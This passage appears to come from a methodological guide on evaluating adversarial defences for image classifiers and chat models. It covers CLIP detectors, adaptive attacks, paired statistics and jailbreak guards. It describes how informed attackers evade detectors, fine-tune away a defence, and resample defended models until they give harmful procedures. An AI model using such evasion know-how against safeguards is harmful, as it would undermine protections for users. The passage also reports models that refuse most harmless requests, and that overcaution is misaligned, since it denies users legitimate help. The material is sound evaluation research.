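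A damaged or less capable model also makes fatal errors, even without the defence's training. So the experiment has four conditions: the original model, the original after an attack, the defended model, and the defended model after a new attack designed for it. The defence's effect is the flaw rate of the attacked defended model minus that of the attacked original. This is the real gain, R(g, A_g) − R(f, A_f), with flaw rates in place of accuracies.

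| Model | Fatal flaws, defended and attacked | Floor: undefended and attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 83.9 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 6.4% | 55.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | 27.4 points |

The defence appears to work better on gpt-oss-20b than on GLM-4.5-Air if the floor is ignored. Accounting for the floor makes the effect on gpt-oss-20b only half as large, because almost half of that model's answers were already fatally flawed without the defence. The 27.4-point difference is also uncertain (95% interval 11.9 to 42.9), and the difference on 100 fresh prompts was 13.5 points.

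The right baseline to subtract depends on the question. In another test, the attacker tried to repair the defended version of Qwen3-14B by fine-tuning it on correct answers to harmless questions, which cut the flaw rate from 83.4% to 42.4%. The attacked original had a rate only 8.3 points lower after the same fine-tuning, so the defence accounted for only a small part of the remaining flaws. But an attacker who faced no defence would have had no reason to attempt the repair, and without it the attacked original had a flaw rate of 20.4%, which is 22 points lower than the repaired defended model's. Russinovich therefore uses the original with the repair fine-tuning to isolate what remains of the defence, and the original without it to measure how much worse off the attacker is.

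The flaw rate is measured on single answers, but an attacker can ask the same question many times. Combining 64 answers per prompt produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts on the defended Qwen3-14B but 62.5% on the defended Qwen3.5-27B, which Russinovich calls an important failure of the defence.

Both papers also use language models as judges. When Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same saved answers, all four sets of scores showed the same direction of effect for ECSO with the privileged input, but the attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. For *Fool's Gold*, one human expert checked 154 of the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws but also found flaws in many answers that the judge had passed. A stricter judge would also find more flaws in the undefended model's answers, so it wouldn't necessarily make the defence look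 better. Adjusting for the expert's verdicts roughly halved the estimated gains, but they stayed positive for every audited model that had met the study's criteria.

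## How should a detector attached to the shared model be scored?

A detector flags inputs that look like attacks. The system can then reject a flagged input by giving no answer, or try to correct it. Some detectors are separate models, like the text guards that never received the images, but many rely on evidence from the base model. A detection rate doesn't tell us how often attacks on such a system succeed, because it doesn't measure whether the system's answers are right.

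### Evidence from the base model

Some detectors read activations, the values a model's layers compute on the way to an answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten early detectors. One was a small network attached to the inner layers of an image classifier. Another compared the last hidden layer's values for an input with its values for training images that had the predicted label.

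Other detectors add noise and measure drift, the distance that the image's representation moves in response, as ReACT-CLIP's gate does at two noise levels.

*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. The defence TTC treats unusually small drift under weak noise as a sign of an attack. The newer gate adds strong noise, up to 24/255, and flags the image if its drift exceeds 0.85.

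They suggest that the reversal happens because an attack pushes the representation into a small, isolated region, where weak noise leaves it but strong noise moves it out. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, FARE and DeltaCLIP-L, clean and attacked images showed no meaningful difference in drift. This fits the explanation, but it also means a developer who replaces plain CLIP with FARE can't keep using the detector.

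Sharing makes these detectors cheap. The drift gate needs only one extra run of CLIP's image encoder. But sharing also means that a single change δ to the image affects both the classification and the detector's evidence. If φ stands for the shared layers, h for the rest of the classifier and s for the detector's score, then

$$f(x+\delta)=h(\varphi(x+\delta)),\qquad s(x+\delta)=d(\varphi(x+\delta))$$

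where d is whatever the detector does with the shared values. Images from an attack that only tried to fool h may well have unusual values of φ. An informed attacker can look for a change that fools h and also keeps s looking normal. Someone with white-box access to f already has most of what this search requires. The noise-based detectors for CLIP have no trained weights of their own, so the attacker only needs to know the settings.

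### When does an attack succeed?

Against a system that rejects flagged inputs, an attack succeeds only if the answer is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the input. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, builds this into a definition of robustness. With ⊥ for a rejection, the joint score is

$$J(g,\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i]\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf 1\big[g(x_i+\delta)\in\{y_i,\bot\}\big]$$

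The system gets credit for an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. Without the condition on the clean image, a detector that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

An attack succeeds on an image only if it fools the classifier and the detector doesn't flag it, so the evaluator has to record both results for the same altered image. Separate averages don't show how often both happen together. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 60 of 100 images, and the detector flags 60 of the 100. If the detector flags exactly the images that fooled the classifier, the attack never succeeds. If it flags all 40 that the classifier got right and only 20 of the others, the attack succeeds on 40.

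It's also a mistake to test the classifier and the detector with separate attacks. If one attack fools the classifier but gets flagged, and another avoids the detector but doesn't fool the classifier, both fail, but a third might fool the classifier without being flagged.

If a system corrects flagged inputs, an attack can succeed even when it is flagged, because the corrected answer can still be wrong. In an extreme case tested by Malik and colleagues, a gate using DefendCLIP's drift measure flagged every attacked image at 16/255, but DefendCLIP classified only 10.64% of images correctly at that budget because its correction was too weak. Rejecting the flagged images would have stopped the attack, but the system would have given no answers for them.

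ReACT-CLIP's gate also flagged every attacked image at 16/255. Only the 66.52% of images that plain CLIP had classified correctly were attacked, and ReACT-CLIP's accuracy was 59.83%. So at least a tenth of the attacked images were flagged and still got a wrong answer. A system that tries to correct what it flags should therefore be scored on its final accuracy, with the detection rate used only to help locate failures.

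### Setting the threshold

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both, so neither rate means much alone. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. They prefer a curve of one rate against the other, which lets a reader compare detectors at any threshold.

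To set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, the evaluator runs the detector on clean images that aren't in the test set and finds the score that only 1% of them exceed. The evaluator fixes this threshold before running any attack. This doesn't require guessing what attacks will look like, and the false positive rate should carry over to new clean images of the same kind. Using more images gives a more precise estimate of that rate. If 10 of 1,000 clean images exceed the threshold, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

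Neither of the two recent CLIP gates got its threshold this way. *Beyond False Stability* uses a threshold of 0.85 because this gave the highest average of clean and attacked accuracy on eight datasets. The main tests include the same eight datasets and use the same attack. The gate also helped on ImageNet and four of its variants, so the threshold probably isn't specific to those eight datasets, but it still depends on what attacks on plain CLIP look like. ReACT-CLIP's threshold of 0.7 is also a compromise between clean and attacked accuracy on its test datasets.

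At that threshold, ReACT-CLIP's gate has a true positive rate of 93.24% on attacks at 1/255 and a false positive rate of 4.56%. The older gate, based on drift alone, flagged 85.15% of the same attacks, with a false positive rate of 25.78%. ReACT-CLIP's gate is better on both rates, so we don't need the full curve to compare the two at that operating point. We would need it to compare ReACT-CLIP with a detector tested at a 1% false positive rate.

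### How many alarms are real?

The share of alarms that are real attacks also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacked, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Here are the results for 100,000 images, using ReACT-CLIP's rates at 1/255. The attack shares are invented.

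| Share of images attacked | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46,620 | 3,380 | 2,280 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,324 | 676 | 4,104 | 69% |
| 1% | 932 | 68 | 4,514 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 93 | 7 | 4,555 | 2% |

The top row corresponds to a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images. If only one image in a thousand is attacked, the same detector raises about 49 false alarms for every real one. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% without losing any true positives would still leave about 11.

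The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. A person who reviews every flagged image would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones, but a system that corrects what it flags may still give the right answer after a false alarm.

The same reasoning applies to choosing a threshold by the plain average of clean and attacked accuracy. That average gives both equal weight, as if half of all inputs were attacked. For any other share, the defence raises overall accuracy only if

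$$\pi>\frac{\text{clean accuracy lost}}{\text{clean accuracy lost}+\text{attacked accuracy gained}}$$

In *Beyond False Stability*, undefended CLIP is right on 76.1% of clean images and almost no attacked ones. TTC with its original gate is right on 61.7% of clean images and 69.7% of attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of images are attacked. Replacing that gate with the strong-noise gate leaves attacked accuracy almost unchanged at 69.6%, but it is still a large practical improvement because it raises clean accuracy to 73.2% and lowers the threshold to about 4%.

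These figures weight every error equally, but a wrong answer chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. They also use attacks on plain CLIP. If informed attackers succeed more often, the break-even point is higher.

### What ReACT-CLIP's rates cover

Malik and colleagues measured the true and false positive rates only on images that plain CLIP classifies correctly. This makes sense for the true positive rate, because an attacker gains nothing by causing an error that CLIP already makes. But it's a problem for the false positive rate, because users also submit clean images that CLIP misclassifies, and the gate may flag those too. Such images made up about a third of the test images.

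The published figures only narrow the false positive rate on all clean images to between about 3% and 37%. It would be about 3% if the gate flagged none of the images CLIP gets wrong, and about 37% if it flagged all of them. The real rate is probably above 4.56%, because CLIP's confidence is often low on images it gets wrong, and small distortions may then change its label probabilities more. If so, even more of the alarms in the table above would be false.

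The 93.24% also covers only attacks that ignored the gate, so it doesn't measure how often an informed attacker could fool CLIP and leave the gate closed.

The strong-noise gate has the same limitation. *Beyond False Stability* justifies using attacks on plain CLIP partly by arguing that noise serves only as a detection signal and the defences that follow work on the original image. This isn't a good reason, because an attacker can try to keep drift below 0.85 whether or not the system uses the noisy image for anything else.

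The paper tests four kinds of attack at 4/255, and with TTC the average of clean and attacked accuracy stays between 70.2% and 71.4%. One of the attacks is a version of PGD with EoT, but it apparently still targeted plain CLIP, which has no randomness to average over. The results suggest that the drift signal doesn't depend on one attack algorithm, but they don't show whether it survives an attack aimed at the signal.

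### Ten detectors from 2016 and 2017

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, none of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who knew how it worked. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them.

The detector attached to a classifier's inner layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that didn't account for the detector, the best version trained caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. An attack that did account for it evaded it completely. This attack had to make changes to the images that were 34% larger on average than without the detector, but people still couldn't see them.

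Another detector checked several inner layers in turn and rejected an image if any check failed. Its developers reported that the first check alone caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. When Carlini and Wagner trained and tested it on a stronger attack, the full series of checks rejected 92% of clean handwritten digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images. False positives add up when any check can reject an input, so the evaluator has to measure the false positive rate of the whole system.

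Some detectors relied on a peculiarity of the data. One used a statistical difference between clean and attacked images of digits that came from the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in this dataset but not after an attack. On CIFAR-10 there was no detectable difference. Another detector compared values in the last hidden layer, but 80% of attacked CIFAR-10 images looked more typical of their new label than the originals did.

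The most successful detector switched off parts of the network at random and measured how much the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, but a better attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attack would have greatly overestimated the detector.

On CIFAR-10, this detector made the attacker change images about five times as much. The changes were still invisible, so Carlini and Wagner count the detector as defeated, though not completely. They measured the average size of a successful change rather than setting a fixed budget. Under a tight budget, a fivefold increase could stop many attacks, so the result doesn't show that such a detector is useless at every budget.

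The ten results show that a difference between clean images and the images from one attack may not hold for adversarial images in general, though they don't prove that every detector fails. The recent noise-based gates for CLIP rest on a difference of this kind, and neither of the two papers includes an attempt to remove it.

### Detection at one distance, classification at half of it

Rejecting a suspicious image seems easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr proved that the advantage amounts to at most a factor of two in the size of the attack, if computing time doesn't matter. For any rejecting system g, there is an ordinary classifier c, which never rejects anything, such that

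$$\text{robust accuracy}(c,\epsilon/2)\;\ge\;J(g,\epsilon)$$

and c is at least as accurate as g on clean images. The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The classifier c works as follows.

1. Run g on the incoming image. If g gives a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects the image, search every image within a distance of ε/2 for one that g accepts, and return its label.
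3. If no such image exists, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image x for which g earns credit in the joint score. This means that g accepts x and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of x. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x′. If g gives x′ a label, that label is right, because x′ is within ε of x. If g rejects x′, the search in step 2 must find an image within ε/2 of x′ that g accepts, because x is one. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so g's label for it is right.

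The search makes c impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If ε/2 is 4/255, each value can take up to nine levels, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to check. A gradient search would be faster, but with a neural network it may not find an accepted image even when one exists.

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, again with a slow search. This detector rejects an image if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Its clean accuracy may be lower than the classifier's, because it also rejects clean images near a boundary between labels.

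We can use the theorem to check a detector's published rates without running an attack. If they really describe the worst case, then

$$J(g,\epsilon)\ge 1-\text{clean error}-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$$

where FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector misses. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of at most 19% for changes of up to 4.0 in ordinary Euclidean distance. That implies a joint score of at least 56%, and therefore a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10%.

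He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best ones available. Most of their developers had tested only fixed attacks. For handwritten digits, the 2021 detector's claimed budget was larger than the average distance from an image of one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker with that budget could often replace the digit with another.

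A suspicious result doesn't prove that a detector fails, because the implied classifier is slow and nobody has ruled out that slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr argues that this is unlikely to explain the gap, since evidence suggests that training data limits robustness more than computing power does. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, also fit the factor of two. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector had a joint score of 37% at 8/255.

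The benchmark figures date from 2021, so an evaluator should use the best current classifier instead. The theorem also explains why comparing a rejecting system with an ordinary classifier at the same budget makes the rejecting system look better than it is. Testing the classifier at half the budget is more informative.

Suppose that ReACT-CLIP's gate rejected images instead of correcting them. The rates that Malik and colleagues report imply that about 59% of all images would be classified correctly when clean and flagged when attacked at each of the four budgets up to 16/255. If that figure held against worst-case attacks, it would mean that a classifier could reach 59% robust accuracy at 8/255, averaged over twelve datasets. The best of the three adversarially trained versions of CLIP in the same study kept 0.47% accuracy at 8/255. Malik and colleagues don't claim that their detection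 rates hold in the worst case, but reading those rates as protection against informed attackers assumes that they do.

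## What does a valid comparison look like, step by step?

The protocol below compares a base model f with a defended model g that shares its weights. The order matters because the first two steps settle choices that an experimenter might otherwise make after seeing the scores.

1. State what the attacker knows about the weights, the wrapper, its thresholds and its random numbers. This determines which attacks count.
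2. Tune the defence on different images, and as far as possible different attacks, from those in the final test. Otherwise the score partly measures how well the developer fitted the test.
3. Measure both clean accuracies and fill all four cells, with attacks built on f and on g, each scored on both models. Without all four, a transfer gap or a badly built attack can go unnoticed.
4. Put equal effort into attacking f and g. A model that faces a weaker attack looks more robust than it is.
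5. Count an input that a model gets wrong without any attack as an error for that model. An attack shouldn't be able to earn the input back.
6. Score each input by its worst result over the clean version and every set of attacked versions. An attacker needs only one version that works.
7. Run the controls. They show whether the code works and whether something other than the defence could explain the result.
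8. Report the costs. A small gain may not be worth a large loss of speed or clean accuracy.

### Before the first attack

The statement about the attacker should be specific enough that someone else could build the attack. For ReACT-CLIP, it might be that the attacker has CLIP's weights and the wrapper's code, knows that the gate opens at 0.7, and can't predict the random noise. It should also include how many attempts the attacker gets and what else the attacker controls. Some defences process a batch of images together, and Croce and colleagues note that an attacker may then be able to influence one image in the batch or all of them.

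The images are easy to separate, but the attacks are harder because there are fewer to choose from. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest one known. It probably isn't the strongest any more, since the developers have tuned the defence against it. The experimenter can largely avoid this problem by designing an adaptive attack after the defence is final.

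The attacker doesn't need the same separation. An experimenter can tune an attack's step size on the test images, because any altered image that fools the model within the budget is a real failure, however the experimenter found it.

### Equal effort with different attacks

An attack that works well on f may hardly work on g, so running the same attack on both may not be a fair comparison. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, but no single strategy would have broken them all. The developers of almost all these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

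One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the output jump, so ordinary gradients are of little use to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each of 100 attack steps, which cut accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defence used a network trained with an unusual loss function, and attacking it with that same loss was enough to cut accuracy to below 0.5%.

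Giving both attacks equal computing time isn't fair either. ReACT-CLIP runs CLIP's image encoder 14 times per image. A 100-step attack on it that averages over ten noise draws per step would need about 14,000 encoder runs, while 100 steps of PGD on plain CLIP need about 100. If both attacks were limited to 100 runs, the attack on ReACT-CLIP couldn't finish its first step, which takes 140.

The experimenter should strengthen each attack on both models until more effort stops helping, and report how many attack designs they tried on each. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed, and they mention that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier studies. Extra work on f matters little if its accuracy under attack is already 1%, but it matters a lot if f is a robust model and the claimed gain is two or three points. If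 the attacks built on g fool f much more often than the direct attack on f does, the direct attack was weak.

### Whose mistakes decide which images to attack?

An experimenter can save time by not attacking an image, but only if the model under test already gets it wrong. Malik and colleagues attacked only the images that plain CLIP gets right, whichever defence they were testing. This stops label leakage as they define it, but it makes the defended model's score depend on plain CLIP's mistakes.

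On EuroSAT, the defences TTC and DOC each classify about 53.1% of clean images correctly, compared with 42.59% for plain CLIP. Each must therefore correct CLIP's errors on at least 10.5% of all images, and none of those images were attacked. Counting them as correct gives the defence credit for images that nobody tested under attack, while counting them as errors denies it credit for corrections that might have survived one. Malik and colleagues seem to have counted them as errors, since DOC's score at 16/255 is only 2.32%.

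The selection also includes images that, before any attack, f gets right and g gets wrong. Since g has already failed on these, it shouldn't get credit if it happens to classify an attacked version correctly, as AOM did for many CIFAR-10 images.

The experimenter should test g by attacking every image g classifies correctly, and do the same for f. Both totals include every test image, and an image misclassified without an attack counts as an error. When g is right and f is wrong, the experimenter still needs an attack built on f for that image, which AutoAttack doesn't supply by default.

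Attack success rates that leave out a model's clean errors can hide the same problem. Suppose f gets 660 of 1,000 clean images right and still gets 50 of them right under attack, which gives an attack success rate of 92%. A defended model that gets only the 100 easiest images right, and still gets the same 50 right under attack, has a success rate of 50%. The defended model is no more robust and far less accurate, even though its attack success rate is much lower.

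### The worst result for each image

Let A be the collection of versions of each image, including the clean one, the attacks built on f and the attacks built on g. For a model m, the score is

$$W(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in A}\mathbf 1\big[m(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The experimenter tests both models on the same collection of attacks. The difference W(g) − W(f) is the supported gain, the gain that remains after every attack tried.

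Croce and colleagues combined two attacks in this way when they added the test-time defence HD to three robust classifiers with separate weights.

| Classifier | Alone | With HD, attack built on classifier | With HD, attack built on HD | With HD, worst result per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Second | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Third | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

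Counting per image lowered the scores by only 0.1 to 0.6 points compared with the better attack alone, but this removed all or most of the apparent gain for the second and third classifiers. It required no extra attacks.

If the defence uses random noise, the experimenter should run g on each version of the image many times with fresh noise, average the results for each version, and then take the lowest average. Testing each version only once and keeping the worst result would penalise g for bad luck. For example, if g classifies an image correctly 95% of the time and no attack makes any difference, it would pass a single test on each of five versions only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). But if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, the unlucky runs are real failures, and the experimenter should count them.

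### A worked example

This example uses 1,000 test images and a defence with no random steps. All the numbers are invented. The table shows how many images each model gets right.

| | Scored on f | Scored on g |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 660 | 640 |
| **Attack built on f** | 10 | 580 |
| **Attack built on g** | 25 | 60 |
| **Worst result per image** | 10 | 50 |

An experimenter who used only the attack built on f would report a gain of 580 − 10 = 570 images, or 57 points. Under the attack built on g, g is still right on 60 images, but it gets ten of those wrong either when they are clean or under the attack built on f. In the worst case, then, g is right on 50 images and f on 10, so the supported gain is 40 images, or 4 points.

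To find out whether 4 points could be chance, the experimenter compares the two models image by image. Five images survive on both models, 45 only on g, 5 only on f, and 945 on neither. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 50 images on which the models differ:

$$\frac{(45-5)^2}{45+5}=32$$

If the defence made no difference, each of those 50 images would be equally likely to survive on either model. A statistic of 32 or more would then occur less than once in ten million tests. When the models differ on only a few images, the experimenter should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the probability directly, as for coin tosses.

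The same counts give a 95% confidence interval for the gain:

$$\frac{45-5}{1000}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{45+5-(45-5)^2/1000}}{1000}=0.040\pm0.014$$

The gain is therefore 4.0 ± 1.4 percentage points. If the experimenter had treated the two models as tested on separate sets of images, the margin would have been 1.5 points, so pairing narrows it only slightly here.

Pairing helps much more with clean accuracy, where the two models usually agree. Suppose the defence makes 30 clean answers wrong and corrects 10, so the number correct drops from 660 to 640. The paired calculation gives a loss of 2.0 ± 1.2 points. Without pairing, the margin would be 4.2 points, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the defence had lowered clean accuracy.

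The selection rule can also change the result. An experimenter who attacked only the 660 images that f classifies correctly, but still gave g credit for the ten it corrected, could raise the supported gain from 4 points to as much as 5.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from testing on 1,000 images, not the possibility of a better attack. If somebody found an attack that fooled g on 30 of its 50 surviving images, the gain would fall to 1 point, well outside the interval.

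### Controls for other explanations

The identity wrapper, the binarization test and the checks against clean accuracy and smaller budgets can reveal mistakes in the experiment. For a randomised defence, Carlini and colleagues also recommend fixing the random numbers to see whether the attack then works. When Croce and colleagues did this with contrastive purification, the measured accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for only a small part of the defence's score.

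Two further controls test whether the defence's main idea is responsible for a gain.

#### A wrapper with the same amount of computation

Many wrappers run the base model several times on altered copies of the input. This could help for reasons unrelated to the wrapper's particular idea, because averaging several outputs can improve accuracy and any extra processing can disrupt an attack that wasn't designed for it. An identity wrapper can't test for these effects because it returns f's output unchanged.

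The experimenter therefore needs a control wrapper that does the same amount of work but lacks the defence's idea. For ReACT-CLIP, the control could compute all the usual corrections but apply each one to a different image from the one it was meant for. The number of encoder runs and the typical size of the corrections would stay the same, but the corrections would no longer point in a useful direction. The experimenter should run this wrapper through the whole protocol, including an attack designed for it. The difference between its worst-case score and g's is the part of the gain that can be attributed to the defence's idea.

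Malik and colleagues didn't run such a control, but one of their comparisons is fairly close to one. TTE is an older defence that combines the model's outputs for several transformed copies of an image. These are the accuracies under PGD-10 attacks built on plain CLIP.

| System | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| TTE | 38.09% | 9.33% | 1.13% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.83% |

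At 1/255, TTE achieves almost two-thirds of ReACT-CLIP's reported gain, so much of that gain may not depend on ReACT-CLIP's method. At 16/255, TTE achieves about 2% of the gain, so combining transformed copies alone doesn't explain ReACT-CLIP's score there. TTE isn't a true control, because it was designed to improve robustness and may use a different amount of computation.

#### A separately trained base model

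All the figures for f and g come from one set of shared weights. Testing more images makes those figures more precise, but doesn't show whether the defence would help another model. The experimenter should therefore add the same defence to a second base model from a separate training run and repeat the protocol.

Croce and colleagues did this with three classifiers in their experiment with HD, which changed worst-case accuracy by −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points. They might have concluded that HD does harm if they had tested only the first classifier, or reported a tiny gain if they had tested only the third.

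Malik and colleagues tested ReACT-CLIP on many datasets, but only with one version of CLIP. Testing a second model is especially important for this defence because a drift signal similar to the one it uses disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

The experimenter has to decide whether to retune the defence for the second model. Keeping the old settings tests whether a user could install the defence as it is. Retuning tests whether the idea works more generally, but it needs new tuning data.

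### What changes for language models

The protocol still applies when f is a chat model and g is the same model with a guard or an adapter, but a prompt can then produce different results.

#### Sampled answers

A chat model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Always choosing the most likely token reduces this variation but doesn't guarantee identical scores. In Zhang and colleagues' study of guards, ECSO did nothing when there was no image, so the tests with and without it ran the same model twice. Although the model chose the most likely token every time, attack success was 69% in one run and 68% in the other.

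Rerunning the whole experiment can change the results more. Zhang and colleagues found differences of up to 10 points between runs, so the experimenter should alternate between f and g instead of testing them weeks apart.

If a guard only blocks requests or passes them on, some of this noise is visible in the results. When a prompt gets a harmful answer only with the guard present, the difference must come from random variation or an error by the judge.

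#### Prompts as the unit of pairing

It is best to collect several answers to each prompt from both systems. Let h_f(i) be the share of f's answers to prompt i that are harmful, and h_g(i) the same for g. The reduction in harmful answers and its 95% interval are

$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n},\qquad d_i=h_f(i)-h_g(i)$$

where d̄ is the average of the differences, s_d is their standard deviation and n is the number of prompts. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts are still 100 independent units, not 1,000. If a model always gave the same ten answers to a prompt, treating them as independent would make the interval about three times too narrow.

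An adaptive attack will usually produce different wording for f and g, so the experimenter pairs the results by the original request. When a test is meant to use the same attack text on both systems, the text should match exactly. Zhang and colleagues disguised some of their requests with a language model that could give a different version each time, so they disguised each of those requests once and used that version in every condition.

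#### A judge that makes mistakes

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. Suppose this judge correctly labels 90% of harmful answers and wrongly labels 5% of harmless ones as harmful. If f gives harmful answers to 50% of prompts and g to 10%, the measured rates will be 47.5% and 13.5%. The defence will then appear to reduce the rate of harmful answers by 34 percentage points instead of 40.

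In this example, the judge makes the effect look smaller because it errs equally often on both systems. If the judge has more trouble with one system's answers, for example because g often refuses first and then partly complies, the effect can look either larger or smaller than it is. People should therefore check a random sample of answers from each system, without knowing which system wrote them, so that the experimenter can estimate the judge's error rates for f and g separately.

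#### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try again after a refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an attempt succeeds 60% of the time on f and 6% of the time on g, a difference of 54 percentage points. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them will almost always succeed at least once against f and will do so 95% of the time against g. Real prompts differ in difficulty and attackers learn from failures, so the experimenter should measure the success rate over many attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate. Both systems should face the same number of attempts, and the report should give success rates for one attempt and for the full number.

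### Counting the costs

A defence can lower clean accuracy, and it also adds computing time. ReACT-CLIP runs the encoder 14 times per image: once on the original, three times for the gate (on two noisy copies and one distorted copy), and ten times on the noisy copies it averages. By the same count, DefendCLIP needs 13 runs and AOM needs 11. None of these three needs gradients when classifying an image. TTC, DOC and MAC do, so counting only encoder runs would understate their computing time.

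The published procedure for ReACT-CLIP prepares the correction before checking the gate, so it does ten unnecessary runs whenever the gate stays closed. Checking the gate first would reduce the number of runs for those images from 14 to four. Croce and colleagues point out that measured running times also depend on the hardware and on how well the code is optimised, so experimenters should report both the time and the number of runs.

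A defense can make a chat model refuse harmless requests, and a system that refuses nearly everything will always have a low attack success rate. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of the matched harmless requests under the setting where attacks on them succeeded least often.

### What the existing checklists already require

Most of this protocol comes from earlier advice. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues covers the attacker's knowledge, clean accuracy, adaptive and transferred attacks, and results for each input. It also suggests removing the parts of a defence meant to provide security and attacking what is left. If the remaining model still looks robust, the attack probably isn't working. The wrapper with equal computation extends this idea.

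They also want researchers to release their code and trained models. In one project they mention, rebuilding defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

In 2022, Croce and colleagues added six recommendations for evaluating defences that run an optimisation on each input. The recommendations cover which attacks to run and how to run them properly. They don't include reporting how much computation a defence uses, although the paper's own results include prediction times.

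Neither checklist includes testing f with attacks built on g, or putting as much effort into attacking f as into attacking g. Both also leave out paired statistics, a wrapper with equal computation and a second base model. They were written mainly to find out whether g is robust, but these additions matter when the claim is that g is more robust than f because of its defence.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the same is true of these eight steps. An experimenter could complete all of them with a poor attack on g and still get the wrong answer.

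### What to report

The middle column continues the invented example of 1,000 images.

| Item | Example | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Knows the weights, code and thresholds; one attempt per image | Any secrets, and why they would stay secret |
| Attack limit | 8/255, any wrong answer counts | For text, the rules for changing a prompt |
| Tuning data | 2,000 separate images | Attacks used for tuning |
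| Clean accuracy | f 66.0%, g 64.0% | 30 answers made wrong, 10 corrected |
| Attack built on f | f 1.0%, g 58.0% | Steps, starting points and effect of doubling the steps |
| Attack built on g | f 2.5%, g 6.0% | The same, and the number of attack designs tried |
| Worst result per image | f 1.0%, g 5.0% | Every attack included in the count |
| Supported gain | 4.0 ± 1.4 points | 45 images survive only on g, 5 only on f |
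| Controls | Worst-case scores for the equal-computation wrapper and a second base model | Results of the identity wrapper and binarization test |
| Costs | Model runs and time per image | False alarms, or refusals of harmless requests |
| Language models only | Not applicable | Answers per prompt, number of attempts, judge's error rates for each system, and who produced the refusals |
| Released files | Code, weights and attacked images | Both models' answers to every input |
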